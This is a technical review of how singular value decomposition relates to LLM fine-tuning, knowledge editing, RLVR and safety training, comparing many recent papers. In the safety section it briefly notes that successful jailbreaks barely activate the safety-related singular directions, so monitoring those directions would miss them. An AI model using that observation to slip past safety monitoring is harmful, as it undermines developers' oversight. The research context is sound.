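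*MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, which introduced MiCA, compares different choices of singular vectors for the matrix B. On a test of knowledge from newly learned blog posts, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 73.75% with randomly chosen singular vectors, and the paper reports that the bottom singular vectors did better than both these and the top ones. This suggests that the bottom singular directions are a good place to store new knowledge. Because the random directions also came from the SVD, the ablation doesn't show whether a random subspace unrelated to the SVD would do better or worse.

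*SOLAR* (2026) claims that directions from the SVD of W describe fine-tuning updates more compactly than random ones. But its formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry of each singular vector. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 64 and the singular vector a length of 1, so their sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with the original vector. If the implementation follows the formula, SOLAR's directions are almost entirely random, and its success would be evidence that random directions are good enough for describing these updates.

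There is also reason to doubt that fine-tuning naturally works through singular values. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that restoring the original singular vectors in fine-tuned models changed performance much more than restoring the original singular values. SVF shows that some improvement is possible without rotating the vectors, but it leaves open whether their original directions are special.

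### PiSSA and MiLoRA under reinforcement learning

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared over a dozen fine-tuning methods on the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it with RLVR on about 17,400 maths problems, using rank 32 for the LoRA variants, and averaged its accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
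|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5% |
| Training all weights | 44.9% |
| DoRA (a LoRA that learns the size and direction of weights separately) | 46.6% |
| LoRA | 42.5% |
| VeRA | 40.7% |
| MiLoRA | 18.0% |
| PiSSA | 0.2% |

The model performed far worse after training with PiSSA than before, so the training destroyed existing abilities. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between PiSSA, which concentrates training on the top singular directions, and RLVR, which normally avoids them.

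MiLoRA's reward rose at first, but then training failed, although by that logic it should have done well. Yin and colleagues broke down its final update by singular direction and found a sharp spike at the very top of the spectrum, almost the same as PiSSA's. They argue that the tail singular values are so small that MiLoRA's starting product BA is practically zero. On their account, the initialization therefore doesn't keep the update in the tail, and the gradient, which is strongest along the top directions, shifts the update toward them.

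This explanation is incomplete, because an ordinary LoRA starts with BA at exactly zero and trained without trouble. The learning rate may also have contributed, at least for PiSSA. A small change δB to the factor B changes the product by δB·A, which is larger when A is larger, and PiSSA's factors start large because they contain the square roots of the largest singular values. Yin and colleagues used one learning rate for all methods and report alternatives only for LoRA. A lower rate might have let PiSSA train normally, but the learning rate wouldn't explain MiLoRA's trouble, because its factors start small. Yin and colleagues also tested both methods only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and left them out of the follow-up on a 7-billion-parameter model.

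Yin and colleagues conclude from VeRA's result that RLVR needs more freedom than a few scaling vectors provide. SVF has about as little freedom, yet reinforcement learning with SVF improved Llama and Mistral, although on easier tasks. Yin and colleagues did not test SVF. If it also worked in their set-up, where scaling random directions achieved nothing, that would be some of the best evidence for the singular basis.

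### Editing thousands of facts

Unlike fine-tuning, knowledge editing is meant to change single facts, such as who holds an office, without affecting anything else. MEMIT (2022) computes these changes directly and adds them to MLP matrices. A few hundred edits usually work, but after a few thousand the model breaks down. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) traces the breakdown to the top singular directions and proposes a filter, REVIVE, that protects them.

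REVIVE first writes an edit in terms of the singular vectors of the matrix it will change:

ΔW = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, with αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ

SVFT uses the same form, but here the edit already exists and the coefficients only describe it. REVIVE then finds the smallest k for which the top k singular values make up at least a tenth of the total, and deletes every term in which i or j is at most k. The remaining edit neither reads from nor writes to the protected directions.

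In the example matrix with singular values 3 and 1, an edit that adds 1 to the top left entry has all four coefficients αᵢⱼ equal to 0.5. Protecting the top direction removes three quarters of the edit's squared size and leaves only 0.5u₂v₂ᵀ, which has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). In a real matrix, at most a tenth of the directions are protected, so an edit spread evenly over all directions would lose much less.

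The filtered edit leaves the top k pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ unchanged. But like PiSSA, REVIVE depends only on the subspace that the top k directions span, so rotating them within that subspace would not change the result. In practice, Zhang and colleagues recompute the SVD before each batch of edits, so the filter protects the top directions of the current matrix.

### Why repeated edits damage a model

Their explanation is that many abilities depend on the top directions, that each edit disturbs those directions slightly, and that the disturbances add up. They support each part with an experiment on the MLP matrices of Llama 3 8B.

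To locate general abilities, they kept only the top pieces of each matrix and tested the model on language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Pieces making up 5% of the total singular value preserved about 62.6% of the original performance. But most of these tasks are yes-or-no questions, so a model that kept the answer format and guessed might preserve a similar share. *LoRA-XS* illustrates this problem with the paraphrase task MRPC. Keeping the top tenth of the singular values in a fine-tuned model's value matrices gave 69.6% accuracy, and keeping the bottom tenth gave 31.6%. Keeping the bottom nine tenths also gave exactly 31.6%, which suggests that the model always gave the same answer. Always giving the opposite answer would score 68.4%, barely less than the top tenth did. Keeping the top half raised accuracy to 85.1%, close to the full model's 88.7%, so in that case the top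 directions did carry most of the ability.

Zhang and colleagues then divided the spectrum into groups that each had a tenth of the total singular value, and added random disturbances of equal size to different groups. Disturbing the input directions in the top group caused a sharp loss, while disturbing those in the tail caused almost none. But the top group contained the fewest directions, so each received a larger share of the disturbance. If activations are also stronger along the top singular vectors, the same change to the matrix has a larger effect on its output there. These two effects might explain much of the top directions' fragility.

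Finally, they applied 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds and tracked both the matrix and the model's abilities. Performance was stable at first, fell quickly after round 10 and was almost gone by round 20. The top singular vectors of the edited matrix gradually rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. But the similarity between the original and edited top subspaces dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had been falling for several rounds.

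The original directions can also remain intact when the new top vectors are perpendicular to the old ones. If we add 10 to the smaller singular value of the example matrix, the values become 3 and 11, and the new top vector is perpendicular to the old one, but the old piece is unchanged. Something like this probably happens during editing, because the edits become very large. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 edits with MEMIT increased the norm of the matrix from 106 to 20,947, while with REVIVE it reached only 163.

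### What protecting the top directions achieved

The filter provides stronger evidence because it intervenes on the suspected cause. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits. On the CounterFact dataset, an edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, and a neighbouring fact is preserved if the model still assigns the higher probability to its true answer. On ZsRE, the model has to output the correct answer.

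| Editing method | CounterFact edits | CounterFact neighbours | ZsRE edits | ZsRE unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.0% | 89.7% | 35.7% | 31.8% |
| MEMIT | 62.3% | 48.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% | 32.0% |
| NSE | 77.6% | 86.1% | 45.6% | 31.3% |
| NSE with REVIVE | 98.9% | 65.7% | 94.4% | 32.2% |

By this point MEMIT alone had ruined the model, and its 62.3% on CounterFact is not far from the 50% expected by chance. With REVIVE, nearly all the edits worked, and the model kept an average of 86% of its original performance on general language tasks. With MEMIT alone, that performance had dropped to almost zero after 3,000 edits, while AlphaEdit, a method designed for long series of edits, lasted until about 8,000. When Zhang and colleagues ran 20,000 edits on CounterFact, adding REVIVE raised the success rate by an average of 75%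 relative to the same methods without it.

However, the edits were not very selective. They didn't affect answers to unrelated questions, but the share of neighbouring facts left intact fell from 89.7% to 62.2% with MEMIT and REVIVE. NSE, which restricts each edit to a few relevant neurons, preserved far more of them when used alone. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is partly because NSE's edits often fail, which is reasonable, since an edit that has no effect leaves neighbouring facts unchanged.

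The main REVIVE experiments compare it with unprotected editing, so they don't test whether protecting an equally large random subspace would help. It probably wouldn't help as much, because a random subspace of that size would normally overlap with only a small part of each edit. Limiting the size of the edits wasn't enough. PRUNE, which caps the singular values of each edit, scored 60.0% on CounterFact and zero on ZsRE. Adding REVIVE raised these scores to 80.6% and 56.6%. The choice of directions therefore seems to matter, at least at the level of subspaces.

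### Shared directions and handles for behaviour

These results count against controlling behaviour through the top directions. If a top direction controlled particular facts, blocking edits along it should make those facts harder to change, but blocking the top directions made editing far more successful. The simplest explanation is that many abilities share these directions, so any change to them has side effects, and that specific facts can be written along other directions. PiSSA's collapse is consistent with this explanation, as is the finding that the largest singular directions of attention heads often track nothing more specific than word frequency.

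A direction can therefore be important and still be useless for controlling a particular behaviour. Turning down a direction that every task depends on will reduce an unwanted behaviour, but only by impairing everything else the model does as well.

SVF comes closest to steering, because it changes behaviour at run time by rescaling singular values. But its multipliers are for maths, programming and science questions, and its tests measure accuracy. None of the fine-tuning experiments in *Transformer-Squared*, *SVFT*, *SVFit* or *VectorFit* targets a named behaviour such as tone or refusal. Ahmad and colleagues' pronoun experiment targeted one, using a handful of singular directions in GPT-2 Small, but it needed amplification to work both ways. This is very little evidence that singular directions can be used to steer a current model.

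Researchers who do steer named behaviours have mostly relied on other tools. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compare steering vectors, LoRA and direct changes to an MLP output matrix on traits such as psychopathy and power-seeking. They treat all three as cases of one formula. A layer that computes Wh + b from an activation h instead computes

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Steering vectors change only b, and LoRA changes only W. SVF would fit the same formula, with multipliers 1 + m₁(zᵢ − 1), so one could train them on refusal and then turn the strength up or down.

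Xu and colleagues also provide a way to check whether such control is selective. For each prompt, they take two answers that differ only in the target trait. The difference between the answers' log-probabilities measures how strongly the model prefers the trait, and their total probability measures whether it can still reply sensibly. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, all three tools gave similar curves. Preference for the trait rose roughly in proportion to strength while strength was small, then levelled off. The ability to reply sensibly was best near zero strength and declined on both sides. Rescaling singular values could count as a privileged way to steer only if it achieved a better trade-off than these tools and outperformed rescaling the same number of random directions.

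## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to singular values and vectors

Ordinary post-training can change a weight matrix in any direction, so its effect on the SVD is a test of whether the singular basis is privileged. In most measurements, the singular values stay roughly the same while the vectors move. If a pretrained model's behaviours lay along its singular directions, training could change them by strengthening some directions and weakening others, which would produce the opposite result. However, any small change to a large matrix would produce part of the measured pattern.

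### How to measure the change

Researchers measure changes in singular values by comparing the sorted lists from before and after training. They take the ratio of each new value to the old one, the norm of the difference between the lists, or the cosine between them. The cosine ignores uniform scaling, so it stays at 1 if every singular value grows by 10%.

The simplest measure of how training changes singular vectors is the cosine between the old and new vectors with the same index. It fails when two singular values swap order, because it then compares unrelated vectors. Principal angles avoid this by comparing subspaces. If the columns of U and U′ are the top k left singular vectors before and after training, the cosines of the k principal angles are the singular values of UᵀU′. These angles are listed in increasing order, so the first angle may not describe the first singular vector. For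 example, with k = 2, if the top vector turns 40° out of the subspace and the second doesn't move, the principal angles are 0° and 40°.

SVFT and REVIVE write the weight difference ΔW in terms of the old singular vectors, which gives the matrix P = UᵀΔWV. To first order, the diagonal entries of P change the singular values and the off-diagonal entries rotate the singular vectors. If W is not square, ΔW can also have a part whose input or output directions lie outside the span of the old vectors. The SVD of ΔW itself shows how concentrated the change is in a few directions.

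### Singular values barely move

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared singular values before and after 29 training stages, such as SFT of a base model or RL on the SFT version. The models came from eight families and had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after each stage always exceeded 0.9999. Apart from uniform scaling, the lists therefore differed by less than 1.5% of their norm.

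Fine-tuning can scale a weight matrix's singular values almost uniformly. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) measured the ratio of new to old singular values in the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After either instruction tuning or distillation (training on long worked solutions from a stronger model), nearly all the ratios in all layers were close to a single number. The attention-output matrices of the distilled models were an exception, with higher ratios. The pattern was also absent when the maths model was compared with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining data.

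Multiplying every singular value by the same number multiplies the whole matrix by that number. Describing this change doesn't require an SVD, and the change doesn't favour any singular direction over another.

In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, by contrast, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions and found that the top singular values grew while the rest hardly changed. They describe the fine-tuning method they built on this finding as rescaling the top singular directions. But their implementation rescales the entries in the first k rows and columns of the matrix, which are ordinary coordinates, so its good benchmark scores are not evidence that rescaling singular directions works.

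### What a random change would do

For a matrix with r singular values, P has r diagonal entries and r² − r others. If ΔW were random, its squared size would be spread evenly over all of them. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, only 0.02% would fall on the diagonal, so a small random change looks like almost pure rotation. In all but two of the model chains that Qi and colleagues studied, the diagonal held at most 1.1% of the squared size of ΔW, which may be more than chance but is still very little.

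*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* reports that restoring the original singular vectors matters far more than restoring the original singular values. This result follows because the values hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the experiment compares keeping the fine-tuning with undoing it. Restoring the values leaves the fine-tuned matrix almost as it was, while restoring the vectors almost recovers the original matrix.

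A better test removes only the diagonal part of the change. Qi and colleagues did this for 25 training stages that had raised the average score on five maths benchmarks by at least one point. In 24 of them, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. But the diagonal part is usually so small that removing it would rarely matter, whatever its direction, so they also tried removing a random part of the same size. In most stages neither removal had an effect beyond noise, so the test can't show which matters more. In one of the two chains with a large diagonal part, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 4.3 points and removing a random part lowered it by 15.2, so the changes in singular values mattered less there than a random part of the same size.

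The exception among the 25 was the distillation of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Without the diagonal part, the distilled model lost 20.3 points. It kept switching approaches without reaching an answer and wrote "Wait" 172 times per response on average, up from 46.

Here the singular values seem to control the model's tendency to second-guess itself. However, this is one of the distilled models in which He and Cao found near-uniform scaling, with extra scaling of the attention-output matrices. Removing the diagonal part therefore probably scaled down whole matrices, especially the attention-output ones. If so, the result shows that the overall scale of the matrices affects self-doubt, but not that self-doubt has its own singular direction. Scaling each matrix by a single number and comparing the effect would settle this.

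### Do SFT and RL rotate the vectors differently?

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) reported in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an early version of the study on forgetting, that SFT and RL rotate singular vectors in almost the same way. The angles started at 25–30°, which they attributed to the leading vectors, and rose to 90° in the tail. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported nearly the opposite in *The Path Not Taken*, where RLVR barely rotated the top subspaces and SFT rotated them much more.

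| Study | Training | Matrices | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | SFT and RL on a card game | An MLP input matrix in the first layer | Principal angles, all vectors | 25–30° rising to 90° for both |
| *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* | The same | A key matrix in the first layer | Principal angles, all vectors | 25–30° rising to 90° for both |
| Zhu and colleagues | SFT and RLVR, mostly on maths and code | All layers | Principal angles, top vectors | Small for RLVR, much larger for SFT |
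| Si and colleagues | SFT on commonsense questions | A sample from attention and MLP layers | Same-index cosine | Top vectors nearly perpendicular, the rest stable |
| He and Cao | Instruction tuning and distillation | Attention and MLP matrices | Rotation of left against right vectors | Nearly identical |

The rise in principal angles from 25–30° to 90° is very probably an artefact. Principal angles are always listed in increasing order, so the curve cannot show that the tail singular vectors rotate more than the top ones. The curve also matches what two unrelated matrices would give. If two random subspaces each fill a fraction a of a large space, with a at most half, the cosine of the smallest angle between them is close to 2√(a(1 − a)), and the other angles spread up to 90°. In Llama 3.2 11B, the model plotted, the right singular vectors of a key matrix span 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions,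 which gives a smallest angle of 30°. The left singular vectors of an MLP input matrix span 4,096 of 14,336, which gives 25°.

The SFT and RL curves may therefore coincide because both are at chance level. A fine-tuned matrix that still works can't be unrelated to the original, so the most likely cause is an error in the calculation. A table in the later version supports this. In it, the top right-singular vectors rotate by less than 1° after SFT, for up to 384 vectors, and by about 1° or less in the RL stage.

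The contrast Zhu and colleagues found is more credible, but it may reflect the size of the updates. When RL follows SFT, the RL update is small. Qi and colleagues measured its norm at 0.4% to 17% of the norm of the two stages combined. Wedin's theorem limits how far an update can rotate a subspace, and the limit is lower for smaller updates. Zhu and colleagues also compared SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-14B with similar maths scores, but similar scores don't imply updates of similar size. In one comparison by Qi and colleagues that controlled for data and compute, the SFT and RL updates were nearly identical in direction and size. They conclude that the label "SFT" or "RL" doesn't determine the geometry.

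The order of training seems to matter. In 12 sequences of SFT followed by RL, Qi and colleagues compared the off-diagonal part of the RL update with that of the SFT update. The cosine between the two was always small. It was significantly below chance in six sequences, weakly above chance in three, and indistinguishable from chance in three. RL after SFT thus mostly uses new directions and sometimes slightly reverses the earlier rotation. Updates from separate SFT and RL runs on the same base model were more similar.

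### Rotation among near-ties

Rotation in the tail also needs to be compared with a baseline, because even small changes can mix vectors whose singular values are nearly equal. Suppose a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has one singular value of 45 and the rest evenly spaced between 0 and 40. A random change with a spectral norm of 1 turns the top vector by only about 1.4°. The other singular values are about 0.01 apart, so the same change heavily mixes the vectors of neighbouring values, even though it is no larger in the tail directions than in the others.

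Near-ties may also explain why the left and right singular vectors rotate together, which He and Cao interpret as the part of post-training that encodes semantic alignment. Adding 0.01 to the top right entry of a diagonal matrix with entries 1.01 and 1.00 turns the left singular vectors by 22.4° and the right ones by 22.6°. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 1, the same change turns them by 0.2° and 0.4°. In general, the difference between the left and right rotations that mix vectors i and j is, to first order, (Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼᵢ)/(σᵢ + σⱼ), where P is the change to the matrix written in its original singular bases. The denominator is the sum of the two singular values, not the gap between them, so a near-tie does not make this difference large. A small change can therefore produce a large rotation only through a near-tie, and the two sides then rotate almost equally.

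In the model Si and colleagues studied, the top singular vectors rotated and the rest stayed in place, which near-ties between singular values do not explain. Some of the apparent rotation could be top vectors swapping places, because the study compared vectors by index. Otherwise, the weight change must have been concentrated in the top singular directions.

Some evidence suggests that rotation of the top singular vectors contributes to forgetting. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* trained models to combine four playing cards into a sum equal to 24, with every face card worth 10, then tested forgetting by changing the face cards' values to 11, 12 and 13. In one version of SFT, the researchers removed from each update every part that read from or wrote to the top singular directions, much as REVIVE does for edits. After 800 training steps, this version solved 11.5% of the changed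 problems and ordinary SFT solved 6.0%, while both scored about 65% on the original game. At 1,200 steps the scores were 7.7% and 4.7%, a difference of seven problems out of 234. The comparison still lacks a control that protects a random subspace of the same size.

### Does RLVR avoid the top directions?

Besides measuring rotation, Zhu and colleagues looked at which individual weights RLVR changes. They call a weight principal if its entry is among the largest in the rank-k truncation of the matrix. RLVR changed principal weights less often than expected by chance. In their account, the size of each RL update is limited because the model's predictions must stay close to those from the previous step. They also attribute the update's tendency to avoid principal directions to the geometry of the pretrained model.

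But a principal weight is a single entry, not a singular direction, and rounding affects which entries appear to change. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which is more finely spaced for smaller numbers. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.0001 changes the stored weight. Near 0.1, they are 0.0005 apart, and the same addition is lost to rounding. Large weights will therefore seem unchanged more often, and principal weights tend to be large. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the principal weights with small stored values, the overlap with RLVR's changes fell further. They take this as support for their account, but rounding would also produce it. Comparing principal weights with other weights of the same magnitude would distinguish the two explanations.

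They also trained models with some weights frozen. When only the principal half of the weights was trained, predictions changed most slowly and accuracy was poor. Training the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed ordinary RLVR. This is stronger evidence than counting changed weights, though rounding could also have slowed the run that trained only principal weights.

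RLVR runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. For five such runs, the overlap between the sets of changed weights (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. To test whether the model's geometry causes this, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices of some layers without changing the model's function. In those layers, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to chance.

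That would happen even if RLVR always changed the same singular directions, because the rotation moves every direction to different coordinates. Comparing the updates in the basis of each model's own singular vectors would avoid this.

RL can use the top singular directions. Zhu and colleagues tried PiSSA, which starts from those directions, at several learning rates. It showed no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at the higher rates, so the learning rate may partly explain why PiSSA failed so badly in the comparison by Yin and colleagues.

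### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can introduce new top singular vectors that resemble none of the original ones, which full fine-tuning usually doesn't do. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) builds on the 2024 discovery of these vectors by Shuttleworth and colleagues, who called them intruder dimensions. Changing the intruders' singular values restored behaviour from before the fine-tuning, which is evidence that intruders cause forgetting.

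An intruder dimension appears when the update has a strong enough component in a direction unrelated to the existing singular vectors. That component produces a singular value above the old spectrum, with a singular vector close to the component's direction, whereas a weak component only perturbs the old vectors slightly. LoRA makes intruder dimensions likely because it concentrates the whole change in a few directions.

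Xie and Alanwar calculate the strength at which this happens from the singular values of the original matrix. They assume that the new component points in a random direction, so that it overlaps about equally with every old singular vector. For a matrix with p singular values and a ratio c between its shorter and longer sides, they define

φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

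The threshold is θ = 1/√D(z), with z slightly above the largest singular value. An intruder should appear once the largest singular value of the LoRA update exceeds θ.

For a square matrix, c = 1 and the threshold is 1/φ(z). If all the singular values but the top one are tiny, each term in the average is about 1/z, so the threshold is about z, the top singular value. If half of the others are 0.8z and the rest are near zero, the average is 1.89/z and the threshold falls to 0.53z, so a component about half as strong as the top direction is enough to cross it. In general, a flatter spectrum has a lower threshold relative to its top singular value.

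They tested the formula on 18 LoRA adapters for seven models by scaling each adapter up or down until an intruder appeared. They counted a top-ten singular vector as an intruder if its cosine with every original singular vector was below 0.5. The formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of the 9,840 matrices. Assigning every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold did about as well (83%), but requires running the tests first. The simpler rule that the threshold equals the top singular value was within a factor of two for 71%, but ranked the matrices slightly better (a correlation of 0.72 versus 0.66). Averaging two versions of the formula, one of which ignores isolated top values, raised the share to 98%. They chose this combination after seeing the results, but it also worked for over 99% of matrices in six adapters that other people had trained.

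Intruders typically appeared at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. About half of the discrepancy disappeared when Xie and Alanwar used the measured overlap between the update and the old singular vectors instead of assuming that the update's direction was random. Most of the rest arose because LoRA updates have several strong components, any of which can cross the threshold first.

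### Testing the threshold

In tests with artificial updates, whether intruders appeared depended on the update's direction as well as its size. Xie and Alanwar applied updates of equal norm to about 24 matrices of a Qwen model. Updates concentrated in one random direction produced intruders in every matrix, at almost exactly the predicted strength. Updates spread over 16 random directions needed about three times that strength to produce them. Updates along existing top directions produced none at any strength.

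Full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders because it spreads the change over many directions. In two models, it spread the change over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and the strongest new component was typically less than 1% of the threshold for creating an intruder.

Another experiment tested whether the matrices above the threshold cause the forgetting. It applied a LoRA update to Mistral 7B at twice its trained strength, either only to the matrices above the threshold or only to those below it, with the total norm matched. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when the update was applied above the threshold, and to 39 when it was applied below. In Qwen and Llama, updating the matrices above the threshold did only about 1.5 times as much damage as updating those below it. Direction and concentration matter, but how much depends on the model.

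In Mistral, capping the strength of the update in each matrix below its threshold cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without harming performance on the new task. But weakening the updates to all matrices equally, by the same average amount, worked about as well, and halving the learning rate cut the rise to 1.12. The formula seems more useful for choosing an overall update strength than for deciding which matrices to protect.

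A top singular vector of a LoRA-tuned matrix W may be an intruder, a direction that fine-tuning added rather than one that pretraining made important. This makes it harder to map the original model's features, but it also means that a fine-tuning run can sometimes leave a trace that is visible in the tuned weights alone.

### A rank-one part of the update

For full fine-tuning, the trace is easier to see in the weight difference ΔW. Several groups have found that keeping only the top singular direction of each ΔW preserves much of the gain from RLVR. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) take the piece σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ of each ΔW, scale it up to the norm of the full ΔW, and add it to the original matrix. Without the scaling, this piece would be too weak to have an effect, because it holds little of the squared norm of ΔW.

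Ye and colleagues also applied the rank-one restriction during training, replacing the total weight change so far with its rank-one part every ten steps and continuing from there. On an arithmetic task, two models trained this way earned noticeably lower training rewards than with ordinary RLVR but did almost as well on the test problems. They conclude that the rest of the update mainly fits the training set.

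They found that keeping only the rank-one part lowered the score on a safety benchmark by about four points in four of five models, and they infer that the other directions preserve safety and knowledge. However, their scores for one Qwen model suggest another explanation.

| Test | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Rank-one part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
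| Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Safety (SafetyBench) | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

The first column is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for this RLVR run. It has the highest safety score even though it contains none of the update, including the directions that supposedly preserve safety. The drop in safety more likely comes from scaling the rank-one part to match the norm of ΔW. If the top direction accounts for 1% of the squared norm of ΔW, this scaling makes it ten times as strong as it was after training. Adding the rank-one part at several strengths would show whether reasoning can improve without reducing safety.

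A direction that carries much of the gain is still the best candidate so far for a singular vector that controls a behaviour, but other parts of the update can also produce much of the gain. Qi and colleagues kept either the off-diagonal part of RL updates or the part outside the span of the old singular vectors. Each often recovered most of the gain, even though the two parts are orthogonal. An RL update therefore seems to contain the same improvement several times over, so removing one part that reproduces the improvement might not eliminate it.

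### How much of ΔW is noise?

Any measure of the rank of ΔW needs a noise baseline, as does any analysis of the spectrum of W. ΔW includes rounding errors from storing the two models and random fluctuations from the choice of training examples. This noise spreads over all singular directions, so even a small amount per weight can make the rank look high.

Suppose that a 4,096-by-4,096 weight difference consists of noise with a standard deviation of 1, in arbitrary units, plus one meaningful direction. The largest singular value of the noise is about 128. If the meaningful direction has a singular value of 640, it is five times as large but accounts for only about 2.4% of the sum of squared singular values. The effective rank is in the thousands, although the update has only one meaningful direction. Ye and colleagues report this combination, a top direction with a large effect but a small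 share of the total.

They argue that the remaining singular values can't be noise because they decline in a regular, almost linear way, but the singular values of a random square matrix do the same. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the smallest 61% of a random square matrix's singular values are spread almost evenly over the lower half of the range. A regular decline is therefore evidence of learning only if it differs from that of a random matrix with the same shape and variance.

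Their theoretical argument for a dominant direction is also incomplete. The gradient from a single token is a rank-one matrix, the product of an error vector and an input vector, and the full gradient averages many such matrices. This is also true of SFT, and an average of many different rank-one matrices can have full rank. One direction must therefore dominate for some other reason, such as error vectors that point in similar directions.

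Rounding is a particular problem for RLVR because its updates are small. Zhu and colleagues found that 36–92% of stored weights did not change in RLVR, compared with 0.6–19% in SFT. Setting most entries of the full-precision update to zero adds an error that spreads across the spectrum, whatever pattern the update had. Differences in rank between SFT and RLVR could therefore partly reflect the number format.

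### Mathematics and alignment training

Very little of this evidence concerns training meant to make models safe or well behaved. Qi and colleagues included models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer, but they tested the parts of the updates only on mathematics. One DPO model didn't improve enough on those tests to be included in the 25 stages. Si and colleagues trained on commonsense questions. He and Cao studied general instruction tuning and distillation, and Xie and Alanwar tested adapters mostly for mathematics and instruction following.

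Zhu and colleagues come closest to studying alignment training. They examined two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, a related method. Both had nearly the same singular values as the original, and their top subspaces had rotated only slightly. This suggests that preference training alters singular values and top subspaces as little as RLVR does. However, the training mainly targeted instruction following, and the measurements don't show which directions changed the models' behaviour.

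## Whether safety behaviour has singular directions of its own

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. If it did this by changing the weights mainly along a few singular directions, developers could protect those directions during later fine-tuning, strengthen them, or check that they are still intact. This requires two conditions: the safety update must be concentrated in a few directions, and other kinds of training must leave those directions mostly unchanged. Most disagreement is about the second condition.

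### Directions that respond to unsafe requests

The idea goes back to Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They built an artificial language in which every input combines a task with text to perform it on. Safety depends on the combination, as it does in English, where "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. They trained small transformers on these tasks, then used SFT, DPO or unlearning to make them answer unsafe inputs with a "null" token, which stood for refusal.

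For the top 15 singular directions of ΔW in the first MLP matrix of a late layer, the values σᵢ(vᵢ·a), where a is the matrix's input scaled to length one, were close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. The top right singular vectors of ΔW therefore worked as detectors of unsafe inputs. Replacing W with W + αΔW, with α > 1, made the SFT model more robust to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) without harming its performance on safe inputs.

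The training almost guaranteed this selectivity. Safe inputs kept their old answers and all unsafe inputs got the same new one, so a successful update had to act mainly on unsafe inputs. The scaling experiment also used all of ΔW, so it doesn't show that individual singular vectors matter. Jain and colleagues repeated some of their analyses on Llama 2 and Llama 3 by comparing the base and chat versions, but the difference between their weights includes everything else the chat models learned.

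Like safe inputs, successful jailbreaks barely activated the top directions of ΔW. Monitoring those directions at run time would therefore miss the requests that the safety training had failed to catch.

Jain and colleagues also found that the left singular vectors of ΔW lay mostly outside the space that the original matrix writes to. This is partly due to the matrix's shape. A matrix with four times as many outputs as inputs can write to at most a quarter of the dimensions of its output space, so a random unit vector already has a component of about 0.87 outside the space it writes to. The better evidence is that this outside component was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning than after safety fine-tuning.

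### Methods that assume a safety subspace

Several methods already rely on the hypothesis. *CSULoRA* (2026) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and keeps enough top singular directions to cover 95% of the squared size of the difference. When someone later trains a LoRA on the aligned model, the method preserves the part of the update inside this subspace and weakens the rest. *LSSF* (2026) fuses a low-rank safety subspace into a model to strengthen its safety. It finds the subspace by running the model on a set of prompts and choosing the low-rank matrix that best preserves the outputs, which is the input-weighted SVD rather than the SVD of the weights alone.

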